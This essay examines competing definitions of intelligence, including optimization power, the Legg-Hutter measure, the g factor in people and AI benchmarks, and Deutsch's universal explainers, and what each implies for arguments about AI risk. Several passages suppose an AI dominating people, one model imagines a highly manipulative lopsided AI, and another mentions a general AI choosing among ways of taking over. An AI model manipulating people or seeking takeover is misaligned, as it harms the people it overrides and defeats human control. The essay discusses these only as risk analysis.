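In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and calculates the probability that a random choice would do at least as well as the agent did. The lower that probability, the greater the agent's success. If the agent gets the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes, the probability is 1 in 1,024, or 1 in 2^10, so the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. If it gets only the 32nd best, the probability is 1 in 32, or 1 in 2^5, so it has exerted 5 bits. These are Ashby's bits of selection, with the agent's preferences determining which items count as right.

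The method needs only the order of the agent's preferences, so it can be used to compare agents that want different things. Average utility can't be used for this, because utilities have no common unit. For example, if you multiply all of an agent's utilities by five, its preferences stay the same.

This measure needs a baseline, which is how likely each outcome would be if nobody were trying. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such proposals, uses a "default distribution" that can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing. If the best outcome would have come about a quarter of the time anyway, achieving it counts as only 2 bits of optimisation. The score therefore depends on the choice of baseline, much as Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the choice of reference machine.

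A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* offered a counterexample that compares two tasks. The first is to produce 10 million binary digits in which no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success takes 9,999,999 bits of optimization. The second is to produce 10 million binary digits that make a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success takes fewer bits, but writing a nice song is hard, while a few lines of code can produce a string of zeros. Yudkowsky replied that the string of zeros seems easy only because we think of the short program immediately. A mind that could only try strings at random would find it harder to produce than the song. That is true, but it means optimization power measures how rare good solutions are, which can be very different from how hard they are to find.

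Yudkowsky also noticed that people don't give much credit for a solution that is obvious to them, however hard it would be for a chimpanzee or a snail. They measure from a base level of intelligence instead of from chance. Measuring this way is very nearly the solution-finding definition. Suppose a random choice would do as well as some AI once in 1,024 tries, and competent people would do as well once in eight. The AI has exerted 10 bits measured against chance, but only 3 measured against people. If people would never do as well, the number of bits measured against them has no upper limit.

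Yudkowsky thought human impressiveness was a poor starting point for a theory because it depends on so many facts about how people search, and he is probably right. But people are the ones who would have to foresee an AI's plans, so the human baseline is more relevant to the risk argument.

### Dividing by resources

A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Luke Muehlhauser, who later wrote about the definition for Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, makes the same point in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve his goals in a much wider range of environments, but he would be no cleverer. Patel's objection about Stalin relies on the same difference between achieving goals and being clever.

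Yudkowsky's answer was to divide optimization power by the resources used, and he called the result "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes specialists such as Deep Blue. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* defends the division by comparing two agents that are equally able to get what they want, one of which needs far more resources. The one that needs fewer resources seems more intelligent.

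The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing optimization by resources "makes little sense", and Yudkowsky conceded that it was naive. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have a ratio of 40 bits per trillion operations. But if each operation were one random guess, a trillion guesses would achieve about 40 bits by luck alone, because 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. Two trillion guesses would add only one more bit, and reaching 80 bits would take about a trillion trillion. The ratio is therefore the same for a mind that does no better than random guessing and one that does far better.

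Dividing by resources also favors systems that use very few of them. A thermostat only makes a one-bit choice between on and off, but it uses so little that it may well score higher than a person. It is also unclear how to add up memory, processing time and money. Market prices would provide a common unit, but Yudkowsky objected that this only leaves the valuing to hedge funds, and a society with stupid hedge funds would get stupid valuations. Hanson suggested instead using a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task varies with each of its inputs. That is more realistic, but it gives a curve for each task instead of one number. Yudkowsky's fallback was a partial ordering of minds given equal resources, which is the comparison that the solution-finding definition already uses.

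Legg and Hutter had rejected including resources in the definition, calling it "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They thought efficiency was important but should be measured separately.

The examples of the rat and the ten billion dollars conflict less than they seem to, because a brain is part of the agent, while money is part of the agent's situation. In the Legg-Hutter formula, an agent is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything it has seen so far, and a bank balance isn't part of that rule. The sum already includes environments in which the agent starts rich and others in which it starts penniless, and every agent faces all of them. Gates's cheque would move Muehlhauser from one environment to another without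 changing his score. His example therefore counts against the verbal definition, at least if one reads it as describing people in their actual circumstances, but not against the formula. Computing power is different, because a faster brain can follow a better rule, and the score fully reflects that.

### Prediction and steering

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides intelligence into "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world". It defines intelligence by the work done rather than by what is inside the thing doing it, just as the word "engine" covers both rockets and hamster wheels. The book's online supplement explains why Yudkowsky and Soares treat prediction and steering separately.

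Predictions can have an objective score. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue and a 20% chance that it's grey. If your score is the probability you gave to the right answer, reporting those numbers honestly scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, on average. Claiming to be certain of blue would score 0.8 on average. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, claiming certainty no longer helps, because a wrong answer would then score minus infinity. The logarithmic score also gives the same total whether you treat the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. There is only one world to predict, so minds with the same information tend to agree more as they get better at predicting it.

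Steering has no such standard, because it depends on where the agent wants to go. If Alice hates pineapple pizza and Bob loves it, a pineapple pizza on the table is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob. Two generals on opposite sides can be equally skilled. More training should therefore improve an AI's predictions without making its goals any better, which is much of why Yudkowsky and Soares are worried. The orthogonality thesis relies on a similar idea, that an agent's skill at reaching goals doesn't determine what its goals are.

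Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of the book, objects to including steering in the definition of intelligence. If intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system is an agent that shapes the world, and the book's premise already contains its conclusion. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict your journey time without being able to clear the traffic.

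Yudkowsky and Soares reply that very good prediction requires some steering. To predict the physical world, you may need to run experiments, and if you find halfway through building the apparatus that you need stronger magnets, you have to get them. Reason answers that this only shows systems unable to experiment will predict less well. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate, but it still wouldn't control the weather.

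The review is right that a definition can't show that any particular AI will try to steer anything. But its claim that language models can't act in the world is out of date. Companies are building systems that steer, regardless of how "intelligence" is defined. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

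### Where the definitions disagree

Given equal resources, the goal-achievement and solution-finding definitions mostly agree. Under both, intelligence depends on what a mind can do, not how it works, and an agent that finds more solutions will usually reach more goals. Genewein and colleagues set a standard for superintelligence that would suit either definition. They require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. This standard compares a superintelligence with what other minds could achieve, and it specifies the experts' time, numbers and tools.

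Even with equal resources they can disagree about the weights. Take agents A and B again, and say that an agent solves an environment if it earns at least 0.5 there. A solves only the maze, while B solves all three environments, so B is the more intelligent under the solution-finding definition on any reference machine. The Legg-Hutter formula put A first on the original machine. (The pass mark matters too. At 0.7, A solves only the maze and B solves only the market, so neither ranks above the other.)

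The two definitions differ more seriously for agents that are rich or well placed. Suppose an heir of no great ability wants a bridge and hires engineers to build it. The heir achieves the goal, but the engineers find the solution. One of Yudkowsky's readers described wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence. That is fair if we judge the heir and the engineers as a team, but it doesn't make the heir more intelligent. Similarly, a dull jailer can hold a brilliant prisoner because the jailer has the key. The prisoner may know five ways to escape that would never occur to the jailer, but can't use any of them without a file.

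If resources count towards intelligence, the jailer is the more intelligent of the two, and the dominance step becomes nearly true by definition, because an AI's money, chips, allies and access to machinery would all be part of its intelligence. "Steering the world" could create the same problem if it means how far an agent actually moves the world, because that is close to what people mean by power. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to intend something narrower. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* they accept that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, which makes sense if steering is a skill, since an agent can have a skill without the means to use it.

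If the definition of intelligence excludes resources, dominance no longer follows automatically from greater intelligence. A prisoner can be more intelligent than the guards and still be unable to leave the cell. Between equally intelligent sides, the one with more resources will usually win. The risk argument therefore needs a rough estimate of how large an advantage in resources a given advantage in intelligence can overcome, and no definition provides one.

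The Legg-Hutter formula doesn't provide it either. A world containing eight billion people who might resist is a complicated environment. If the shortest program for that environment were only 100 bits longer than the one for some simple puzzle, its weight in the formula would be more than 10^30 times smaller than the puzzle's. An agent could therefore lose every conflict with people and still come very close to the top score. However, Legg and Hutter expect an agent with a very high score to do reasonably well in many complex environments, so a high score would be some evidence of danger.

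Measuring intelligence relative to resources also changes how fast AI appears to be becoming more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms make each unit of computation about three times as effective. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 11 times a year. If intelligence means doing more with the same amount of computation, only the factor of three counts, because the other two only add computation. An AI that improved only through added computation might be no more intelligent than before by this measure, but people would still have to deal with everything it could do.

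## The view that there is no single general ability

Both definitions assume that intelligence is general. One refers to a general ability to find solutions, and the other to success in a wide range of environments. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, disagrees. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he told a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly called him "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers the exchange.

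If LeCun is right, AI can't come to exceed people in general intelligence, because nobody has any. An AI's brilliance at mathematics would also be little reason to expect brilliance in a conflict with people. (LeCun denies that intelligence brings any wish to dominate, too, but that is a separate claim.)

### Whether people are general

LeCun's favourite example is chess. A player has to explore a branching tree of moves and replies, and people have too little memory to explore much of it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that humans are bad at chess. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the best player in history, but the paper argues that he is good only by human standards, because it is no longer hard to write a program that plays far better.

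Proponents of this view think people overlook the lack of a single general ability because they define generality by what humans can do, a definition that humans automatically meet. Evolution made us good at whatever survival required, which would explain why walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, even though chess is much easier than walking for computers.

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim instead for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. An AI would qualify if it could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure this intelligence by how quickly the AI learns, and they expect specialists to do best, with one AI for folding proteins and another for folding laundry. They don't settle which tasks count as useful.

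This goal is surprisingly demanding for a paper that rejects general intelligence. A system that had learned to beat people at every task they can do would meet nearly all of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The paper objects mostly to the word "general" and to the idea of building one all-purpose system, so it gives little reason to worry less about what such a system, or a team of specialized systems, could do.

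Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well at everything. By general intelligence, Hassabis means an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models are both roughly general in this sense. Although people play chess badly, he was more impressed that they invented it, and later built the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

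Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems, whatever they could do in theory. Both sides may be right. A person who worked through Deep Blue's program on paper would be general in Hassabis's sense. But a computer can do a billion steps in about a second, while the person would need 32 years at one step a second. The solution-finding definition compares minds that have equal time, so LeCun's sense of "general" is more relevant to it.

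### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 theorem that every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. This seems false, so it helps to check a small case.

Suppose there are three plots in a row and you have time to dig two. Each plot either contains gold or doesn't, so there are eight possible arrangements. A sensible digger starts on the left, then digs the middle plot if the left one had gold and the right plot if it didn't. A perverse digger also starts on the left but then does the opposite, digging the right plot after finding gold and the middle plot after finding none.

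| Left, middle, right | Sensible digger finds | Perverse digger finds |
|---|---|---|
| empty, empty, empty | 0 | 0 |
| empty, empty, gold | 1 | 0 |
| empty, gold, empty | 0 | 1 |
| empty, gold, gold | 1 | 1 |
| gold, empty, empty | 1 | 1 |
| gold, empty, gold | 1 | 2 |
| gold, gold, empty | 2 | 1 |
| gold, gold, gold | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Both diggers find eight lots of gold, as would anyone else who didn't dig the same plot twice. Whatever the first hole contains, each remaining plot has gold in exactly half of the maps that are still possible. The first hole therefore provides no clue that a clever digger could use to choose where to dig next.

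But gold tends to run in seams. If the middle plot never differs from both of its neighbours, we can rule out two maps, the one with gold only in the middle and the one with gold only at the ends. Across the other six maps, the sensible digger finds seven lots of gold in total and the perverse digger finds five.

The usual reply to the theorem is that the real world is like the land with seams, not a random draw from all possible problems, most of which have no pattern. The Legg-Hutter formula avoids the theorem in the same way, by giving more weight to simple environments. A 2014 LessWrong post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, calls the theorem uninteresting as it stands, since nobody needs an AI that does well everywhere. It raises the concern, without proof, that a stronger version might hold, in which a generalist does badly compared with a specialist even on the problems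 that matter to us.

Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it will meet. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that if you spread a finite amount of energy over an infinite number of tasks, each task gets nothing. That would follow if every task needed separate effort, but learning to read helps with law, chemistry and cooking. They acknowledge that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. It can also do harm when the tasks compete for the same capacity, an effect researchers call negative transfer. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

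A reader of the LessWrong post offered people as a counterexample to the idea that building a specialist is always the best way to get a job done. People took up chemical engineering and programming before evolution had produced any animal that specialised in them. The post's writer replied that most animal minds are very specialised, and that people took a long time to become powerful, with each generation building on the last.

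People have to measure how much the tasks that matter have in common, because neither the theorem nor the evolutionary argument determines it.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that some minds are more general than others, because they can reach a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. But they reject a single scale. Any such scale has the same weakness as the Legg-Hutter score, because someone has to choose the weights, and a different, equally reasonable choice could give a very different number.

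People who hold this view also think humans make the mistake of choosing tests that favor themselves, as a dolphin would if it judged people by their echolocation. Nearly all of a person's plans would fail at the bottom of the sea. People attribute that failure to the sea, yet they may attribute a chess program's inability to find city hall to the program.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because they expect it to combine superhuman and subhuman performance in patterns that people don't show, sometimes within one subject. Their main example is image classifiers, which can badly misidentify a picture after a change too small for people to see. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to features that were in the data but invisible to people. Such errors therefore don't prove that the programs understood nothing, as critics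 had claimed, just as optical illusions don't prove that people are stupid.

People who hold this view conclude that neither a ridiculous mistake nor a high score on one kind of task shows whether an AI has outstanding abilities elsewhere. An IQ test may indicate broader abilities in people, but only because those abilities happen to occur together in humans, and they may not occur together in a machine.

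This weakens arguments on both sides of the debate about risk. Sceptics can't dismiss an AI because it miscounts the letters in a word, and people who are worried about AI can't infer from a mathematics medal that it is good at strategy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that the stranger a mind is, the more easily people will miss what it is doing, which supports the idea that an AI could have options nobody had imagined.

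How much this matters depends on how closely different abilities are related. If they rise and fall together, a single scale loses little information, even though someone had to choose how to weight each ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite evidence that abilities are weakly related across species. Researchers have also measured how closely abilities are related in people and in AI models.

### The g factor in people

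In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called g for general intelligence, influenced performance on all the tests.

To extract something like g, a psychologist first rescales the tests so that each has an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 1. With four tests, the total variance is 4. The psychologist then finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.4, the best weights are 1/2 each, and the sum has a variance of 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2, which is 55% of the total. If the tests were uncorrelated, every such sum would have a variance of 1, or 25% of the total.

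This sum is called the first principal component. Factor analysis in the strict sense is slightly different because it uses only the variance that the tests share, so percentages from the two methods are not quite comparable.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component, g, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human test scores. It is also fairly stable, since the g factors that psychologists extract from independently designed test batteries correlate above 0.95. And g predicts how people do at school and at work.

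The meaning of g is less clear. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary of test scores from g as a real capacity that causes them. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the summary could exist without the capacity. Suppose a mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will then share about 36 skills and have a correlation of 0.6. The first principal component of four such tests would account for 70% of the variance, a stronger g than is usually found in people, although none of the 100 skills is general.

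The difference would matter a lot to anyone trying to raise a mind's intelligence. If g is a real capacity, improving it improves performance on all the tests. If Thomson's account is right, improving one skill helps only with the tests that use it, and other skills have to be improved separately.

The LessWrong post on general intelligence also argues that g measures whether human abilities correlate, not the range of tasks they cover. Humans could show a very strong g even if they were hopeless at most possible tasks.

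### A common factor in AI benchmarks

The same method works on AI if models replace people and benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, replace mental tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the newest large study, used a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. The leaderboard had 421 suitable entries, counting a model separately at each effort setting, and 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and the standard checks supported only one factor.

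*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, using 156 models. Krakauer got the highest figure from the smallest sample and warned that it was provisional. An earlier and much larger study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer and Zhu both cite, found a lower figure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looked only at safety tests, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or repeats common falsehoods, and found that a single factor fitted poorly.

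| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 (safety only) | 47% |

Outside safety tests, then, the common factor in AI is at least as strong as the one in people. It also extends across subjects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

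Zhu also predicted models' performance on a benchmark of paid professional work from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those scores accounted for 77% of the variance. Replacing the average with three separate factors raised this only to 81%, and the average predicted better under some other prediction methods.

This is evidence against the view that AI has no general ability, but several things weaken it. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and that alone would produce a common factor. Similarly, height and vocabulary are closely correlated among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so few models the true fall could be anywhere from nothing to about 33 points. Krakauer's figure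 fell from 90% to 77%. A strong factor remains in both cases.

The result also depends on the choice of tests and models. In the safety study, strictness about refusing requests was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an older study of 29 models that found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changing populations of models and to sets of tests too narrow to represent everything a mind might do. Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, coding, finding facts in long documents, following instructions and professional work, but none tests the ability to win a conflict with people.

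Krakauer thinks models are becoming more specialised underneath the general factor. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish this trend. Krakauer also finds that most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively once the general factor is removed, with an average correlation of −0.24, but this is mostly a result of the arithmetic. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights, so removing the factor is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, which makes the correlations average around −0.25 whatever the benchmarks measure.

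Even a very strong factor does not explain why the scores are correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, which matches Spearman's account of g, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, which is close to Thomson's account, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all and developers have the money to supply them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

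A little evidence supports the contingent world. Epoch AI found a second, much weaker component, associated with high scores for carrying out tasks on a computer and low scores for vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude from 2024 and 2025. Their developer, Anthropic, was concentrating on coding agents at the time, and the models' mathematics apparently didn't improve as a side effect.

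Whether the world is deep or contingent matters more to the risk argument than the percentages do. In a deep world, an AI that gets much better at mathematics may also get better at deception or military planning without anyone intending it. In a contingent world, an AI would mostly gain those skills when somebody trained it for them, which would at least give other people a chance to notice. Developers could still add such skills deliberately, and Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to how many abilities they could add this way.

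### How uneven current systems are

All these factors describe differences among AI models, but the risk argument is about how AI compares with people, and a single scale works much less well when it includes people. Most people find certain visual puzzles easy and can only guess at graduate-level science questions, while many models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. A single number cannot represent both results, because people would have to rank above the model for the puzzles and below it for the science.

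The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt to put AI models on one scale. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks. It estimates how hard each benchmark is using models that have taken several of them, and gives models more credit for doing well on harder ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to that month's Epoch AI newsletter.

The Remote Labor Index tests something closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When it appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it released the model in November 2026.

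The model that set the record on the general scale fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index.

These results fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's picture of strange intelligence quite well, but the 41.3% figure is hard to interpret because each project has its own professional. The AI is competing with an animator on one project and an architect on another. Probably no single person could match the professionals on 41.3% of the projects. Fable 5.2 is therefore worse than the best person for each job, but probably better than any one person would be at doing them all. The figure has also risen about sixteenfold in thirteen months,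 so gaps of this kind may not last.

### Different risks from the same evidence

People who agree about these results can still disagree about the danger. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, attribute much of this disagreement to two views that researchers often hold without stating. Realists believe that intelligence is a single capacity, measurable in any system. Pluralists believe that there are many capacities, each suited to its own setting, and no common measure.

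One example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. This works in a desert without landmarks but would work badly in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people have different approximate solutions to the same problem of planning a route. A pluralist would reply that the ant and the person are doing different things, and that only an outside observer sees a single problem.

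Both camps see that larger models do better on many tasks. Realists take this as progress towards general intelligence, and the Microsoft researchers who tested GPT-4 in 2023 called it an early and incomplete version of one. Pluralists think that developers are getting better at the particular tests. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, quoted an engineer who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. (Mitchell was writing in 2021, so she and the Microsoft team were not literally looking at the same results.)

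Realists and pluralists also disagree about abilities that seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right to pass. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90% to 97%, its pass rate rises from 11% to 35% to 74%. A realist may see a new ability emerging, while a pluralist may see steady improvement that looks abrupt only because the task is graded pass or fail.

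Oldenburg and colleagues find that realists worry most about a superintelligence that surpasses people at everything, and look for alignment methods that would work on any system. Realists tend to favor regulating AI by its general capability, for instance with licences. Pluralists prioritize harms in particular fields, such as biased decisions in criminal courts, lost jobs and misinformation, and want separate rules for each use.

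This describes the two camps fairly, but a pluralist who thinks AI has a hundred unrelated abilities could still fear that one of them, such as designing viruses, will lead to catastrophe. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the single scale and warn that a narrow idea of intelligence could make people miss the arrival of a highly intelligent system. Realists can also care about biased courts, and Oldenburg and colleagues point out that many researchers worry about both catastrophe and bias.

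If pluralists count every strategy that suits its setting as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes between them. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists would do better to ask directly how dangerous a system is to others. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly tend to ask what an AI could do instead of how intelligent it is.

### Surpassing people without a single scale

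Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the pluralists that intelligence isn't one quantity, but they don't find this reassuring. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that animal intelligence isn't one quantity either, and people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. People reached the moon despite their many mental limitations. An AI could have limitations and bottlenecks too, but they see no reason why these should stop it near the human level.

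An argument about AI risk does not need a single scale of intelligence. Dolphins are better than people at echolocation, yet people keep dolphins in tanks. This comparison shows that a mind with uneven abilities can be far ahead of another in the abilities that matter, but it doesn't show that AI will be. People surpassed chimpanzees at a combination of toolmaking, planning and cooperation, and whether AI will surpass people at a similarly useful combination depends partly on whether the world is deep or contingent.

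*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* contains a simple model of how a lopsided AI might be more dangerous than a balanced one. In the model, an AI has three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. This favors balance, since a zero in any ability makes the power zero. But suppose three designs would take equal effort to build. One scores 10 on everything, for a power of 1,000. Another scores 20, 20 and 5, for 2,000. The last scores 100 for social ability and 5 for each of the others, for 2,500. If those were the choices, the most powerful AI would be a superb manipulator that was poor at science.

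The conclusion depends on the assumption that raising one ability to 100 takes no more effort than raising all three to 10. If abilities tend to rise together, as the benchmark results suggest they do under current methods, the balanced design becomes easier to build and the advantage of the lopsided one shrinks.

Readers of the post argued about whether narrow or general AI deserved more attention. The writer still considered general intelligence the greater worry, because a general AI can choose among many ways of taking over, while a narrow AI has only one, which has to work. One reader thought the extra power might hardly matter if an AI that was good only at designing weapons could already kill everyone. Another pointed out that a purely narrow AI stops being narrow once it works with a person, who supplies the abilities it lacks.

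## The view that people can understand any solution

People can't echolocate as dolphins do, but they have worked out how dolphins do it. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computation, thinks that people can understand anything that can be explained, whoever or whatever explains it first. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls minds that can do this universal explainers. If he is right, no AI could find a solution that is as incomprehensible to us as vaccines are to chimpanzees.

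### From computation to explanation

Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that people can think anything an AI can. He reasons that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can reproduce the computations of any other. Human brains have such a set, so people are limited only by speed and memory, and technology can equalise both.

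The part about elementary operations is well established, and a single operation, NAND, is enough. NAND takes two binary digits and gives 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. If you give it the same digit twice, it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If you do that to the result of another NAND, you get "and", which gives 1 only when both digits are 1. With enough of these steps, and somewhere to store the results, you can add, multiply or run a chess program. So anyone who can follow the NAND rule can carry out any program, given enough paper and time. Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

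But carrying out a program is different from understanding it. A person who worked through Deep Blue's program by hand would make excellent moves without knowing why they were good. A reader of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post that quotes the book at length, imagined teaching Boolean logic to his kindergarten self. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols, and so could do any computation. But he would have no idea why he was doing any of it, and if he forgot a piece he couldn't work it out again. The theory of computation shows that people can carry out every step of an AI's thinking, but a separate argument is needed to show that they can understand the result.

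Deep Dish's *Book Review* explains that Deutsch thinks computational universality is necessary but not sufficient for understanding any solution. You can hack a Game Boy to run any program, but it still won't write poetry. People can also come up with new explanations, an ability that Deutsch thinks a mind either has or lacks. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he guessed that an ape's brain could run a fully human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. If he is right, apes already have adequate hardware, and their minds differ from ours only in software. But we can't determine from the theory of computation whether human software is the last improvement of that kind.

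Deutsch has two arguments for this view. In one, he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that every thinking being must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. People already do this, so he argues that an AI would have no better method to discover. But two minds that share a method can make very different guesses, and Ashby pointed out that the hard part is selecting the right answer rather than producing it.

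His other argument is a reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch calls this "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He thinks that if we accept a realm only superhumans can explain, we might as well have kept the Greek gods. He admitted to Patel that his own view is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could refute, but he argues that every proposed limit on human understanding is a bad explanation. We have a reason to believe that some mathematical statements are undecidable, because mathematicians can prove it. He sees no such reason to believe that something is too hard for our brains, which could be said about anything.

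Asking for an explanation is reasonable, but the lack of a good argument for a limit is not a good argument that no limit exists. People who couldn't form certain concepts would presumably have trouble describing which ones. As another reader of the forum post observed, they could at most notice that they were confused.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn defended limits of this kind in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but nobody thinks this makes electrons supernatural. McGinn therefore has an answer to Deutsch's complaint about the gods, which is that something can have an ordinary explanation that a particular kind of mind can't reach.

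McGinn asks readers to imagine a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds work. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom, so it might see ice melt and wonder why, but it could never find out. McGinn believes that people are in the same position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness.

Deutsch could reply that this imaginary mind lacks people's ability to guess at things they can't perceive. He could also point to the poor record of people who announce limits. John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong. But that record is biased, because everyone can see when someone breaks through a supposed limit, while a real limit looks just like a problem that nobody has solved yet.

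Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish two kinds of closure, being unable to produce a true theory and being unable to grasp it intuitively. They argue that McGinn claims the first but offers evidence only for the second, since he mostly describes how bewildering the problem feels. People could have a true theory without ever finding it intuitive. Many would say this of quantum mechanics, which physicists use to make very accurate predictions while disagreeing about what it means.

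This is a good objection to McGinn, but an inspector who can verify each line of an AI's plan without understanding the plan as a whole may still approve something terrible.

### The least intelligent species that could do it

Patel challenged Deutsch by comparing people instead of species. In an American survey, 21% to 24% of adults were at the lowest level of literacy, which Patel described as being unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. If everyone is a universal explainer, each of these people could in principle have invented quantum computing.

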